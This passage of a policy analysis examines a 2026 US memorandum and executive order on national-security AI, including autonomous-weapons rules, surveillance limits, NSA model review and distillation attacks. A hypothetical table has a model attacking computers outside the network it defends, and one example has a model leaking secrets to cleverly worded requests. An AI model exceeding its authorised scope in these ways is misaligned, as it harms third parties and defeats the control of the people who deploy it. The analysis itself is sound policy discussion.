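Critics fear losing safeguards that only a developer is well placed to set. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, told the Pentagon that its bans came from knowledge of how the model fails, not from doubts about military expertise. Under the no-disable requirement, a developer that finds a dangerous weakness after delivery can warn the government but can't act alone, so the system stays in use if officials ignore the warning.

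They also object to punishing a company for negotiating. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to Bot Mutiny. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's petition makes a similar argument. The effect on other companies is hard to measure because a company that gives in quietly leaves no public trace. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said in April that the dispute had created substantial business uncertainty, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

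At the May hearing, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* also noted that the Pentagon had not ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Section 3(b) partly addresses this objection, because a termination for convenience is an ordinary procurement tool and doesn't label the company a national security threat. But it applies across the national security enterprise, so a company could lose its business with every intelligence agency after a dispute with the Pentagon alone.

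Losing a leading developer would also undermine the memorandum's aim of getting the best models from several vendors. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from giving up the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The waivers only partly solve this problem, because a company with a one-year waiver has little reason to build products for the agency that granted it.

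The court rulings suggest how agencies could use section 3(b) lawfully. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, refusing a contract term is conduct, and the government may respond to it. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, but it makes ending a contract because of a company's interviews and essays risky. In his memo, Michael complained about both Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An agency that wanted its decision to survive in court would have to keep the second complaint out of both its stated and its actual reasons.

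None of this settles who decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen considers this the deeper question in the dispute and names the developer, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates. In practice, a company that accepts "any lawful use" accepts the judgement of the Pentagon's lawyers, unless a court or Congress overrules them.

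## What does the memorandum change for autonomous weapons and surveillance?

If suppliers such as Anthropic can't set limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, the only limits left are the law and the government's own rules. The memorandum orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but doesn't specify what should change. The memorandum's language on surveillance took effect immediately, but it forbids only activities that are "unauthorized or unlawful", so what it forbids depends on other rules.

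### What the 2023 directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. American policy prohibits neither developing nor using weapons that choose their own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although some news reports have described the directive as a ban on them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

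The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon picks the target, not by how advanced they are. The table's examples are illustrative.

| Category | Definition | Example | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a tank its operator picked | Not required |
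| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Required, except for some non-lethal weapons used against equipment |
| Operator-supervised (a type of autonomous weapon) | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Not required for defending bases, crewed vessels and vehicles, or deployed drones against equipment; otherwise required |

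Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that called it a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The standard requires a person to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to approve each shot. A commander might meet it by sending a well-tested drone for half an hour into an area that held only enemy tanks, without ever seeing the targets.

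In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the 2023 directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention. The official may have meant that the military has always kept a person in the loop in practice, but commanders could reverse that choice.

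Autonomous weapons that need senior review must pass it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design, the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before the military fields the weapon, a second review is held, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, tests must have measured how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. An approved weapon may have to repeat the process if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the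 whole process in cases of "urgent military need".

Outsiders know very little about how often any of this happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming". Even if the Pentagon published a new directive, it would therefore be hard to tell whether officials were approving weapons they would once have rejected.

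### A rewrite without instructions

Section 3(a) of the memorandum gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a yearly review. The new version should ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and without bypassing commanders' authority, and it must follow the memorandum's general policy.

Hegseth could shorten the senior review by citing that policy's instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", or add more testing by citing its requirement that systems be controllable. The memorandum doesn't mention the human judgement standard, the definitions or the two rounds of approval, so he could keep, change or drop any of them.

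A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to object to the pace of the update. Gallego (2026) argued that rushing it could lead to weapons that kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians. An ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by tricking a poorly tested weapon. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He was still waiting when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

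Horowitz was less worried. In his essay for Nguyen and Horowitz, he wrote that people had already expected an update, that it made sense given how fast the technology was changing, and that it might even make a document written for Pentagon officials easier for the public to understand. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own troops, but less reason to worry about one that endangers only civilians far from any American unit, so the directive's checks matter more in that case.

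### Has the Pentagon issued the update?

It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline or has issued an update since. No new text appears to be public, so there is nothing to compare with the 2023 definitions and approvals.

That is weak evidence that the update is late. The Pentagon published the 2023 version, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish the next one. Some members of Congress may know more, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Hegseth updated the directive on time, the committees should have heard by early October. Later acts require the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons,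 and to notify Congress whenever it waives the senior review.

The Pentagon has been preparing to buy far more of the weapons that the directive covers. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, officials were to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if no legislation followed. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the directive.

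Funding is also growing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at roughly $54 billion, compared with the $225 million it started with in late 2025. Many drones would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. But if even a small share needed it, the same few officials would have many more weapons to examine and would be under pressure to shorten or waive the review.

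### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Two proposals for the rewrite came out before the deadline, and both concern definitions. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as something that flies or explodes, although the decision to strike is moving into software that commands many weapons at once. Such software merges feeds from drones and satellites, identifies targets and assigns a weapon to each. Ukraine's Delta system already helps coordinate around 400 types of drone, though people still decide whether to attack. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

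The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a targeting program might not be reviewed. But the directive probably covers more than CSIS suggests, because it defines an operator as a person. A missile that strikes targets selected by a program, with no person choosing them, therefore isn't semi-autonomous. Commanders must get senior approval before using an already approved semi-autonomous missile that way.

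The CSIS definition would still improve the review by having officials examine the software itself. Otherwise they might approve each missile or drone separately and never look closely at the program that directs them all, where a fault could misdirect hundreds of weapons within hours.

CSIS also describes its proposal more broadly, as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that plans fuel deliveries for bombers, and reviewers could not examine every such program. The narrower definition avoids this problem but leaves out tools that only recommend targets to a person. Those tools came under scrutiny during the war in Iran, after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS did not report that AI had picked the school. But if a tool repeats an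 old error and a tired officer approves the strike, the directive treats the decision as human and does not require a senior official to have reviewed the tool.

The CSIS paper recommends that the military build this software quickly and test it in its own exercises, because Russia is already learning from the use of highly autonomous drones in Ukraine. The wider definition it supports is not meant to slow that work.

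Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes keeping the existing categories and clarifying their boundaries. In its main example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if a drone hit something else.

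The directive's glossary partly answers this by excluding general classes of target, and even particular models of tank, from the term "specific target group". An order to attack any tank in the area would therefore make the swarm an autonomous weapon. But the glossary doesn't explain when a formation that has broken up stops being the group the operator selected. The update could settle this by requiring the drones to check with the operator again once they lose sight of the formation, but they would then be useless whenever the enemy jammed their radio link.

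Just Security also points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to run them that way. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously, so whether a weapon needs review can depend on a setting or a standing order rather than on what the machine can do. A clearer rule on who may change that setting would help more than another category of weapon.

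These fixes would be easier to write in 90 days than the CSIS proposal, but the proposal would probably matter more in the long run. The Pentagon could adopt both.

### What "unauthorized or unlawful" leaves out

The memorandum's accountability clause bars the national security enterprise from developing or using AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, contrasts this immediate limit on surveillance with the weapons rules, which the memorandum put off for 90 days.

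That line doesn't forbid any surveillance that is already lawful and properly authorised, however many people it covers. "Unlawful" refers to existing limits in the Constitution and statutes. "Unauthorized" adds cases where someone lacks permission, such as an analyst who uses an agency's model to follow a former partner. Because the clause joins the two words with "or", a superior's permission doesn't excuse surveillance that breaks the law. Anthropic's contractual ban, by contrast, covered mass surveillance of Americans whether or not it was legal.

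Many mobile apps record where a phone goes, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past locations from the phone company. The court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it purchased.

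Imagine that an intelligence agency relies on that reading and buys a year of records for a large American city:

1. The agency receives the movements of two million phones, without names.
2. An AI model works out where each phone spends the night and matches the address to a name.
3. The model lists everyone who attended a particular protest.
4. It writes a profile of each person on the list, including their workplace, doctor and place of worship.

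If the agency's lawyers are right, the purchase is lawful. A person could do the analysis by hand for one phone in about an hour, but doing it for two million would take centuries. The model removes that practical limit, but unless some law restricts the analysis separately from the purchase, doing it faster doesn't make it illegal.

The third step is the easiest to challenge, since singling out people for protesting may violate the First Amendment. Biden's 2024 framework prohibited tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, so an agency lawyer could have cited that rule. Under the memorandum, the lawyer has to argue from the Constitution, and the agency can reply that it was looking for a few violent people in the crowd. Intelligence agencies also have internal rules on keeping and searching information about Americans, and a project that broke them would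 be "unauthorized". But the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them.

### EPIC's objection and the reply

The privacy group EPIC argues that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice, because it dropped the framework's bans on certain uses and its mandatory safeguards without replacing them. EPIC also objects that the clause refers to laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens", while constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States.

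The second objection is weaker than the first. The same clause requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution generally, and a presidential memorandum can't take away rights that the Constitution or a statute gives to noncitizens. Still, an official who read only the memorandum might conclude that a permanent resident's data deserves less care.

Horowitz has the best reply to EPIC. He thinks the right way to govern military AI is to keep people responsible for it, and the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level. The surveillance laws that applied before Biden's framework still apply, and an agency head who breaks one is responsible even if the agency was using AI.

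This reply works better for weapons than for surveillance, because holding someone accountable depends on finding out what they did. When a missile hits the wrong building, there are usually witnesses and wreckage. Someone whose movements an AI model has analysed will probably never know to complain, and the memorandum gives them no right to sue. A published list of forbidden uses lets staff object before a project starts. The governance policy for national security systems, which is either overdue or unpublished, could bring such a list back. Otherwise the clause relies on agencies to police their own secret programmes, and Horowitz himself doubts that many people trust this administration to do that.

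### What Congress put in the defence bill

Both armed services committees approved versions of the annual defence authorisation bill within days of the memorandum, the House committee on 5 June and the Senate committee on 10 June.

According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate version would turn much of the directive into law, including the human judgement standard and the existing senior review. Hegseth could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive. The bill is also meant to make the standard more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. A new repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

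These provisions came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the provisions also draw on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and called for a command much like the one that Hegseth announced in September.

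The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that weapons work against an enemy that adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, so the law could require tests that the office lacks the staff to run.

The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

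The shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but Liang notes that it is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would therefore add little to what the memorandum already orders. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would remain in the bill through final passage.

The Senate version would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS. That would give the agency lawyer in the phone example a statute to cite against the list of protesters, at least if the agency were part of the Pentagon. The committee left out the more specific protections against domestic surveillance in rival Democratic bills.

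## How do the order and the memorandum work together?

Neither document mentions the other. Lawyers and journalists often read them as a package because Trump signed them three days apart and they concern the same few companies. Whether that reading is right depends on how officials presented the documents and where the texts overlap.

### Did officials present them as one policy?

The White House explicitly linked some of its directives. NSPM-12, the memorandum on classified and military networks issued a week later, cites NSPM-11 by number and date, and also cites two older executive orders on cybersecurity. It doesn't cite the order of 2 June, even though that order's first task was to defend the same national security systems.

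The White House fact sheets give little more support. The one on the order does not mention a forthcoming memorandum. The one on the memorandum lists the order among Trump's earlier AI actions without describing a connection. The fact sheet on NSPM-12, *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), lists both, but as separate entries a year apart, because it misdates NSPM-11 to June 2025.

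Officials' remarks also connected the two documents only loosely. White House spokesperson Liz Huston described Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort" in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. When National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach at a security conference in August, he discussed the order but not the memorandum, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*.

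In early May, the White House was weighing an order on vetting new models. At the same time, it was writing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and use the company's new models, Axios reported. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI work. Clayton leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic.

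The administration therefore presented the order and the memorandum as two items on one agenda, but that does not necessarily mean it designed them to work together.

### The two side by side

| | The order's pre-release review | The memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressees | Officials; Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead | Fifteen officials, including the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence |
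| Developer's role | Has its model reviewed and helps design the framework | Supplies AI to the government |
| Means of influence | Invitation | Contract |
| Deciding office | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Agency heads decide whether to end contracts |
| Secrecy | Public text, classified benchmark, unpublished framework | Public text, classified annex, no published standard clause |
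| A company that declines | No penalty in the text | May lose the sale; a repeated pattern of conduct can end existing contracts |

The leading developers can't easily ignore either the memorandum or the review, because their models are the most likely to be covered by the review and they also want government business. Other developers can ignore the memorandum if they sell nothing to national security agencies, and the review if their models are poor at hacking.

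The law firm Ward & Berry gives the fullest joint reading of the two documents in *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide for government contractors. The firm contrasts the order's disclaimer of licensing with the memorandum's power to end contracts. It expects agencies to demand audit rights and more assurances from suppliers, who would have to pass those terms on to their subcontractors.

### The NSA's two jobs

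The order and the memorandum overlap most clearly in the duties they give the director of the NSA. The director decides which models are covered under the order. Under the memorandum, the Secretary of War submits standard testing methods through the director, who also helps write baseline security practices for the whole national security enterprise.

Neither document directs the NSA to combine this work. The tests under the order measure hacking ability, while those under the memorandum measure fitness for government use. The benchmark was also due on 1 August, two months before the testing methods, so the NSA could not have waited for the methods before building the benchmark.

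For the security practices, the memorandum relies on the director's powers as "National Manager" for national security systems. The White House set out those powers in NSPM-12. The director evaluates and certifies the security of these systems. If one faces a serious threat, the director can order the responsible agency to take any lawful action to protect it, even if a contractor runs the system.

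NSA testers might discover during a pre-release review that a model reveals secrets to anyone who words a request cleverly. If an earlier version with the same fault is already running on a classified network, the NSA director could use the National Manager's powers to order the agency using it to disconnect it. This link is an inference, because the order doesn't mention those powers. The review's confidentiality terms might also prevent the NSA from sharing the finding.

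The administration may have chosen the NSA for both jobs deliberately. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) says that draft plans from before the signing appeared to show that the administration preferred intelligence agencies to lead model testing. The article cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. The order gave Commerce only an advisory role, and the memorandum three days later gave it no role. This preference for intelligence agencies in both documents is better evidence that they were designed together than anything in the fact sheets.

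### Does early access lead to early use?

The memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Before a model's public launch, an agency could use the order's 30 days of early access to plan how its analysts would work with the model, prepare secure computers for it and negotiate a price.

The order doesn't provide for any of this, and access to a model for testing is not permission to use it in operations. The Federal Register text makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements, including requirements on use, so a developer could try to limit the government to testing. The memorandum directs agencies to get models by updating their purchasing, and doesn't mention the review as a source.

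Still, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and planned to use it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving it for security tests. The first two fit the memorandum's adoption goals, and the third fits the order's review.

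The 30-day review mainly delays customers outside the government. The government already has the model during that time, so a developer could let an agency start using it if the two sides agreed on terms. Ward & Berry still see a conflict, because one document seems to hold back a model that the other wants agencies to have quickly. They advise contractors to build the 30 days into their release plans so that the review doesn't upset delivery dates.

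Early use doesn't depend on either document. The NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, before Trump signed them, under special arrangements with the company. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

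Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute. The no-disable requirement is aimed at companies and adversaries, so it doesn't cover an interruption that follows an order from another part of the government.

### Help against theft and copying

Section 4(c) of the memorandum offers developers security help in return for working with the government. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The help can include intelligence about threats, mock attacks, background checks on staff, and better physical and digital security at data centres. The agencies can also fund or join security research that companies can't do alone.

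The section mentions "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. A company that wanted to copy Alder's model could send it millions of programming problems, record the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The company wouldn't get Alder's weights, but it could get much of the model's skill at a fraction of what Alder spent. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

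In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

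Better data-centre security wouldn't stop this kind of copying, because the copier has access to the model as a customer. Sharing intelligence would help more. The advisory describes companies spreading their requests across several providers to avoid detection, so each American developer may see only a small part of a campaign that the NSA could piece together.

The advisory addresses the same subject as section 4(c), but the agencies may have written it independently of the memorandum. Two of the three, CISA and the FBI, have no named role in the section. A later statement from the NSA is closer to what the section describes. On 8 December, the agency said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA did not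 name the companies or mention the memorandum.

The order also promises protection, but its confidentiality and insider-risk terms govern how the government protects a model that a developer submits. Section 4(c) helps the developer protect the model itself. A company could join the review or ask for that help without doing both.

The Congressional Research Service nevertheless treats the two as connected, calling the memorandum "a related document" and describing its section 4(c) as supporting the order's objectives. The aims do match, since the order's opening section makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the description of section 4(c) as supporting the order is the Research Service's own.

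### One developer under both documents

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has nearly finished Alder 5. It already supplies Alder 4 to the Army and wants to sell the new model too. The table separates what the order and the memorandum provide from what might follow in practice.

| Step | In the texts | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder submits Alder 5 for review | The order allows up to 30 days' access | NSA analysts use the time to plan their own work with the model |
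| Testers find that it sometimes attacks computers outside the network it is defending | Officials may share assessments with developers | The Army's buyers also hear of the problem |
| Alder asks for help against distillation | Section 4(c) covers willing companies | Companies that joined the review get help sooner |
| The Army buys Alder 5 | The memorandum calls for fast purchasing and rigorous testing | The earlier review shortens the Army's own tests |

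If Alder doesn't submit Alder 5, the order imposes no penalty. The memorandum offers only a weak argument for one, since Trump had made the review voluntary three days before he signed the memorandum. An official might still argue that a company that keeps withholding new models is obstructing the memorandum's policy of getting them to agencies without delay, and that this is the "pattern of conduct" for which agencies must end contracts.

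Alder's standing could suffer in less formal ways, without anyone invoking the memorandum. An Army contracting officer choosing between Alder and a competitor might reasonably prefer the model that the NSA had already examined. Ward & Berry warn that a developer that declines may face questions from customers and contracting officials if a later incident raises security concerns.

Suppose instead that Alder joins the review but insists on keeping the power to suspend the Army's account. It could lose its contracts under the memorandum, but the order doesn't exclude companies in a dispute with the Pentagon. The NSA could still review Alder 5, and Alder could still help choose the trusted partners, though officials might give less weight to its suggestions.

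Anthropic's experience is the best evidence on this point, and it is mixed. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, yet the government helped test Fable 5 before its June launch and invited Anthropic to the August briefing on the framework, so the dispute over contract terms clearly didn't end cooperation on testing. But the export controls of 12 June raised the question of whether the dispute had influenced them, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The administration's allies denied that it had, and a specific jailbreak report is another possible explanation.

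### An exchange of access for contracts and protection

The neatest reading of the two directives is as a bargain in which the government gets early access to powerful models and developers get contracts and help against spies. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, describes part of this bargain in his essay for Nguyen and Horowitz. The government offers developers "lucrative contracts" and security partnerships, and enforces its terms by threatening termination. Nguyen was writing only about the memorandum. The early access comes from the order's review.

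Ward & Berry, a law firm, concludes that the documents are "complementary parts of a single strategy" to protect sensitive systems and speed up adoption, but most of its article describes how they conflict. For example, the order treats the most capable models as things to guard closely, while the memorandum encourages agencies to adapt open-source models and share them across networks. The firm also doubts that a supplier of an open model could meet the no-disable requirement, because anyone can modify such a model.

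That doubt seems overstated, because a stranger who changes a downloaded copy doesn't change the Army's copy. The bigger mismatch is that the review framework reportedly leaves out open models. An agency could therefore adopt a powerful open model that nobody had submitted for pre-release review, and would have to rely entirely on the memorandum's testing.

The exchange reading describes a large developer's incentives well, but neither document requires a company to join the review to win a Pentagon contract, or guarantees a contract to companies that join. The case for this reading would be much stronger if a future solicitation required suppliers to have completed the review, or if section 4(c) agreements included early access to new models.

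### Two answers to two crises

Klare traces the memorandum's contract terms to the dispute with Anthropic, and the order to Mythos's hacking ability. These separate origins explain why the texts don't cite each other and why the order invites developers while the memorandum threatens suppliers. Some early accounts also treated them separately. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* listed the order among several other AI developments that week.

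Yet the crises overlapped. Both involved Anthropic, and the Mythos disclosure made the Pentagon's break with the company a bigger problem, because agencies now wanted a model from a supplier they were supposed to remove. The White House was trying to solve that problem with its guidance in early May, while it considered how to vet new models.

Klare still sees both documents as a move towards caution. The order and the memorandum could have a joint effect even if they originated separately. An official could use both when dealing with the same company without ever having thought of them as one policy.

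### A turn to state control?

A third group of readers sees the government taking charge of the industry. Writing about the memorandum, the firm Ward & Berry argues that the administration has moved control from Biden's central rules into testing requirements and contract terms. If the order's review becomes expected of every leading developer, the government would have influence both before a model comes out and after an agency buys it.

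Reports in December went much further. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He approved of the government's caution, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it for the sake of criticism.

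He did not name the models or explain what rejection meant. If officials decided that a model was unfit for classified networks, they were acting as a customer, which is the role the memorandum gives them. If they stopped a company from releasing a model to the public, that would contradict the White House's position in July that developers need no permission, and it would exceed what the order authorises.

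VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. He says the administration asked them to pause that work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, but he could not establish whether all three companies paused it. Neither the review, which concerns access to models before release, nor the memorandum, which concerns what agencies use, provides for a request to stop a line of research.

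The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) linked the statement to reports, including one from Reuters, that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and had pressured companies into pausing work. In the passages that Lotz quotes, the agency doesn't say whether it asked for a pause or held back a particular model.

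Defenders of the administration can point out that neither document requires a license to develop AI models privately, and that the memorandum's terms apply only to companies that choose to sell to the government. According to CyberScoop, Cairncross told the August conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished it. CSIS also judged the order light-touch.

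This reply is right about the two documents but less convincing about the government's power, because the strongest interventions have come from outside them. Commerce used export controls in June, and the reported request to pause research seems to have relied on persuasion. A developer deciding whether to refuse the NSA would have to consider the possibility of similar interventions as well as what the documents say.

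### When the tester is also a customer

The NSA's double role creates a conflict of interest even if everyone there acts in good faith. The director sets or approves the threshold for covered models, and a lower threshold gives the government a claim to early access to more of them. The NSA's deputy director wants "all the models", so the agency has a reason to set the threshold low. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was set for security reasons or to get access to more models.

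The conflict could also affect what happens to the review's findings. Suppose that during its review, Alder 5 finds an unknown flaw in a router that both American hospitals and Chinese ministries use. The NSA's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw, while its spies might prefer to keep it secret and use it. The order gives the agency a part in the clearinghouse that gets flaws repaired, but neither document settles which aim should come first.

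Wanting to use a model might also make testers too lenient. If the agency were already planning operations around Alder 5, a finding that delayed the model or led Alder to add more refusals would interfere with those plans. The agency's interest in using the model could therefore make its review too strict about who else gets the model and too lenient about the model's faults.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the order gives the government early, privileged access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, but doesn't mention privacy or civil liberties. The memorandum partly fills that gap, since its ban on unlawful surveillance applies to the NSA's use of AI. Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, according to Defense One, though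 those people would work for the same agency that wanted the results.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know how real attacks work and can test a model against methods too sensitive to share with a civilian laboratory. CAISI already tests unreleased models, so VandeHei underrates it by calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test the top models for weaknesses. But the alternatives to the NSA are weak. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, while the NSA has avoided steep cuts despite a purge of its leadership.

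Both documents include some outside checks. The National Cyber Director and the science adviser advise on the order's threshold and review the memorandum's testing methods, but neither document gives them a veto. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority, which would fully separate the tester from the customer.

A developer could achieve part of that separation by contract, agreeing to the review on the condition that the NSA uses the model only for testing and that any analyst who wants it for operations gets it through an ordinary purchase. The order's mention of "use" requirements leaves room for such a term. Ward & Berry advise companies to get protections for their models and data in writing before they hand them over.
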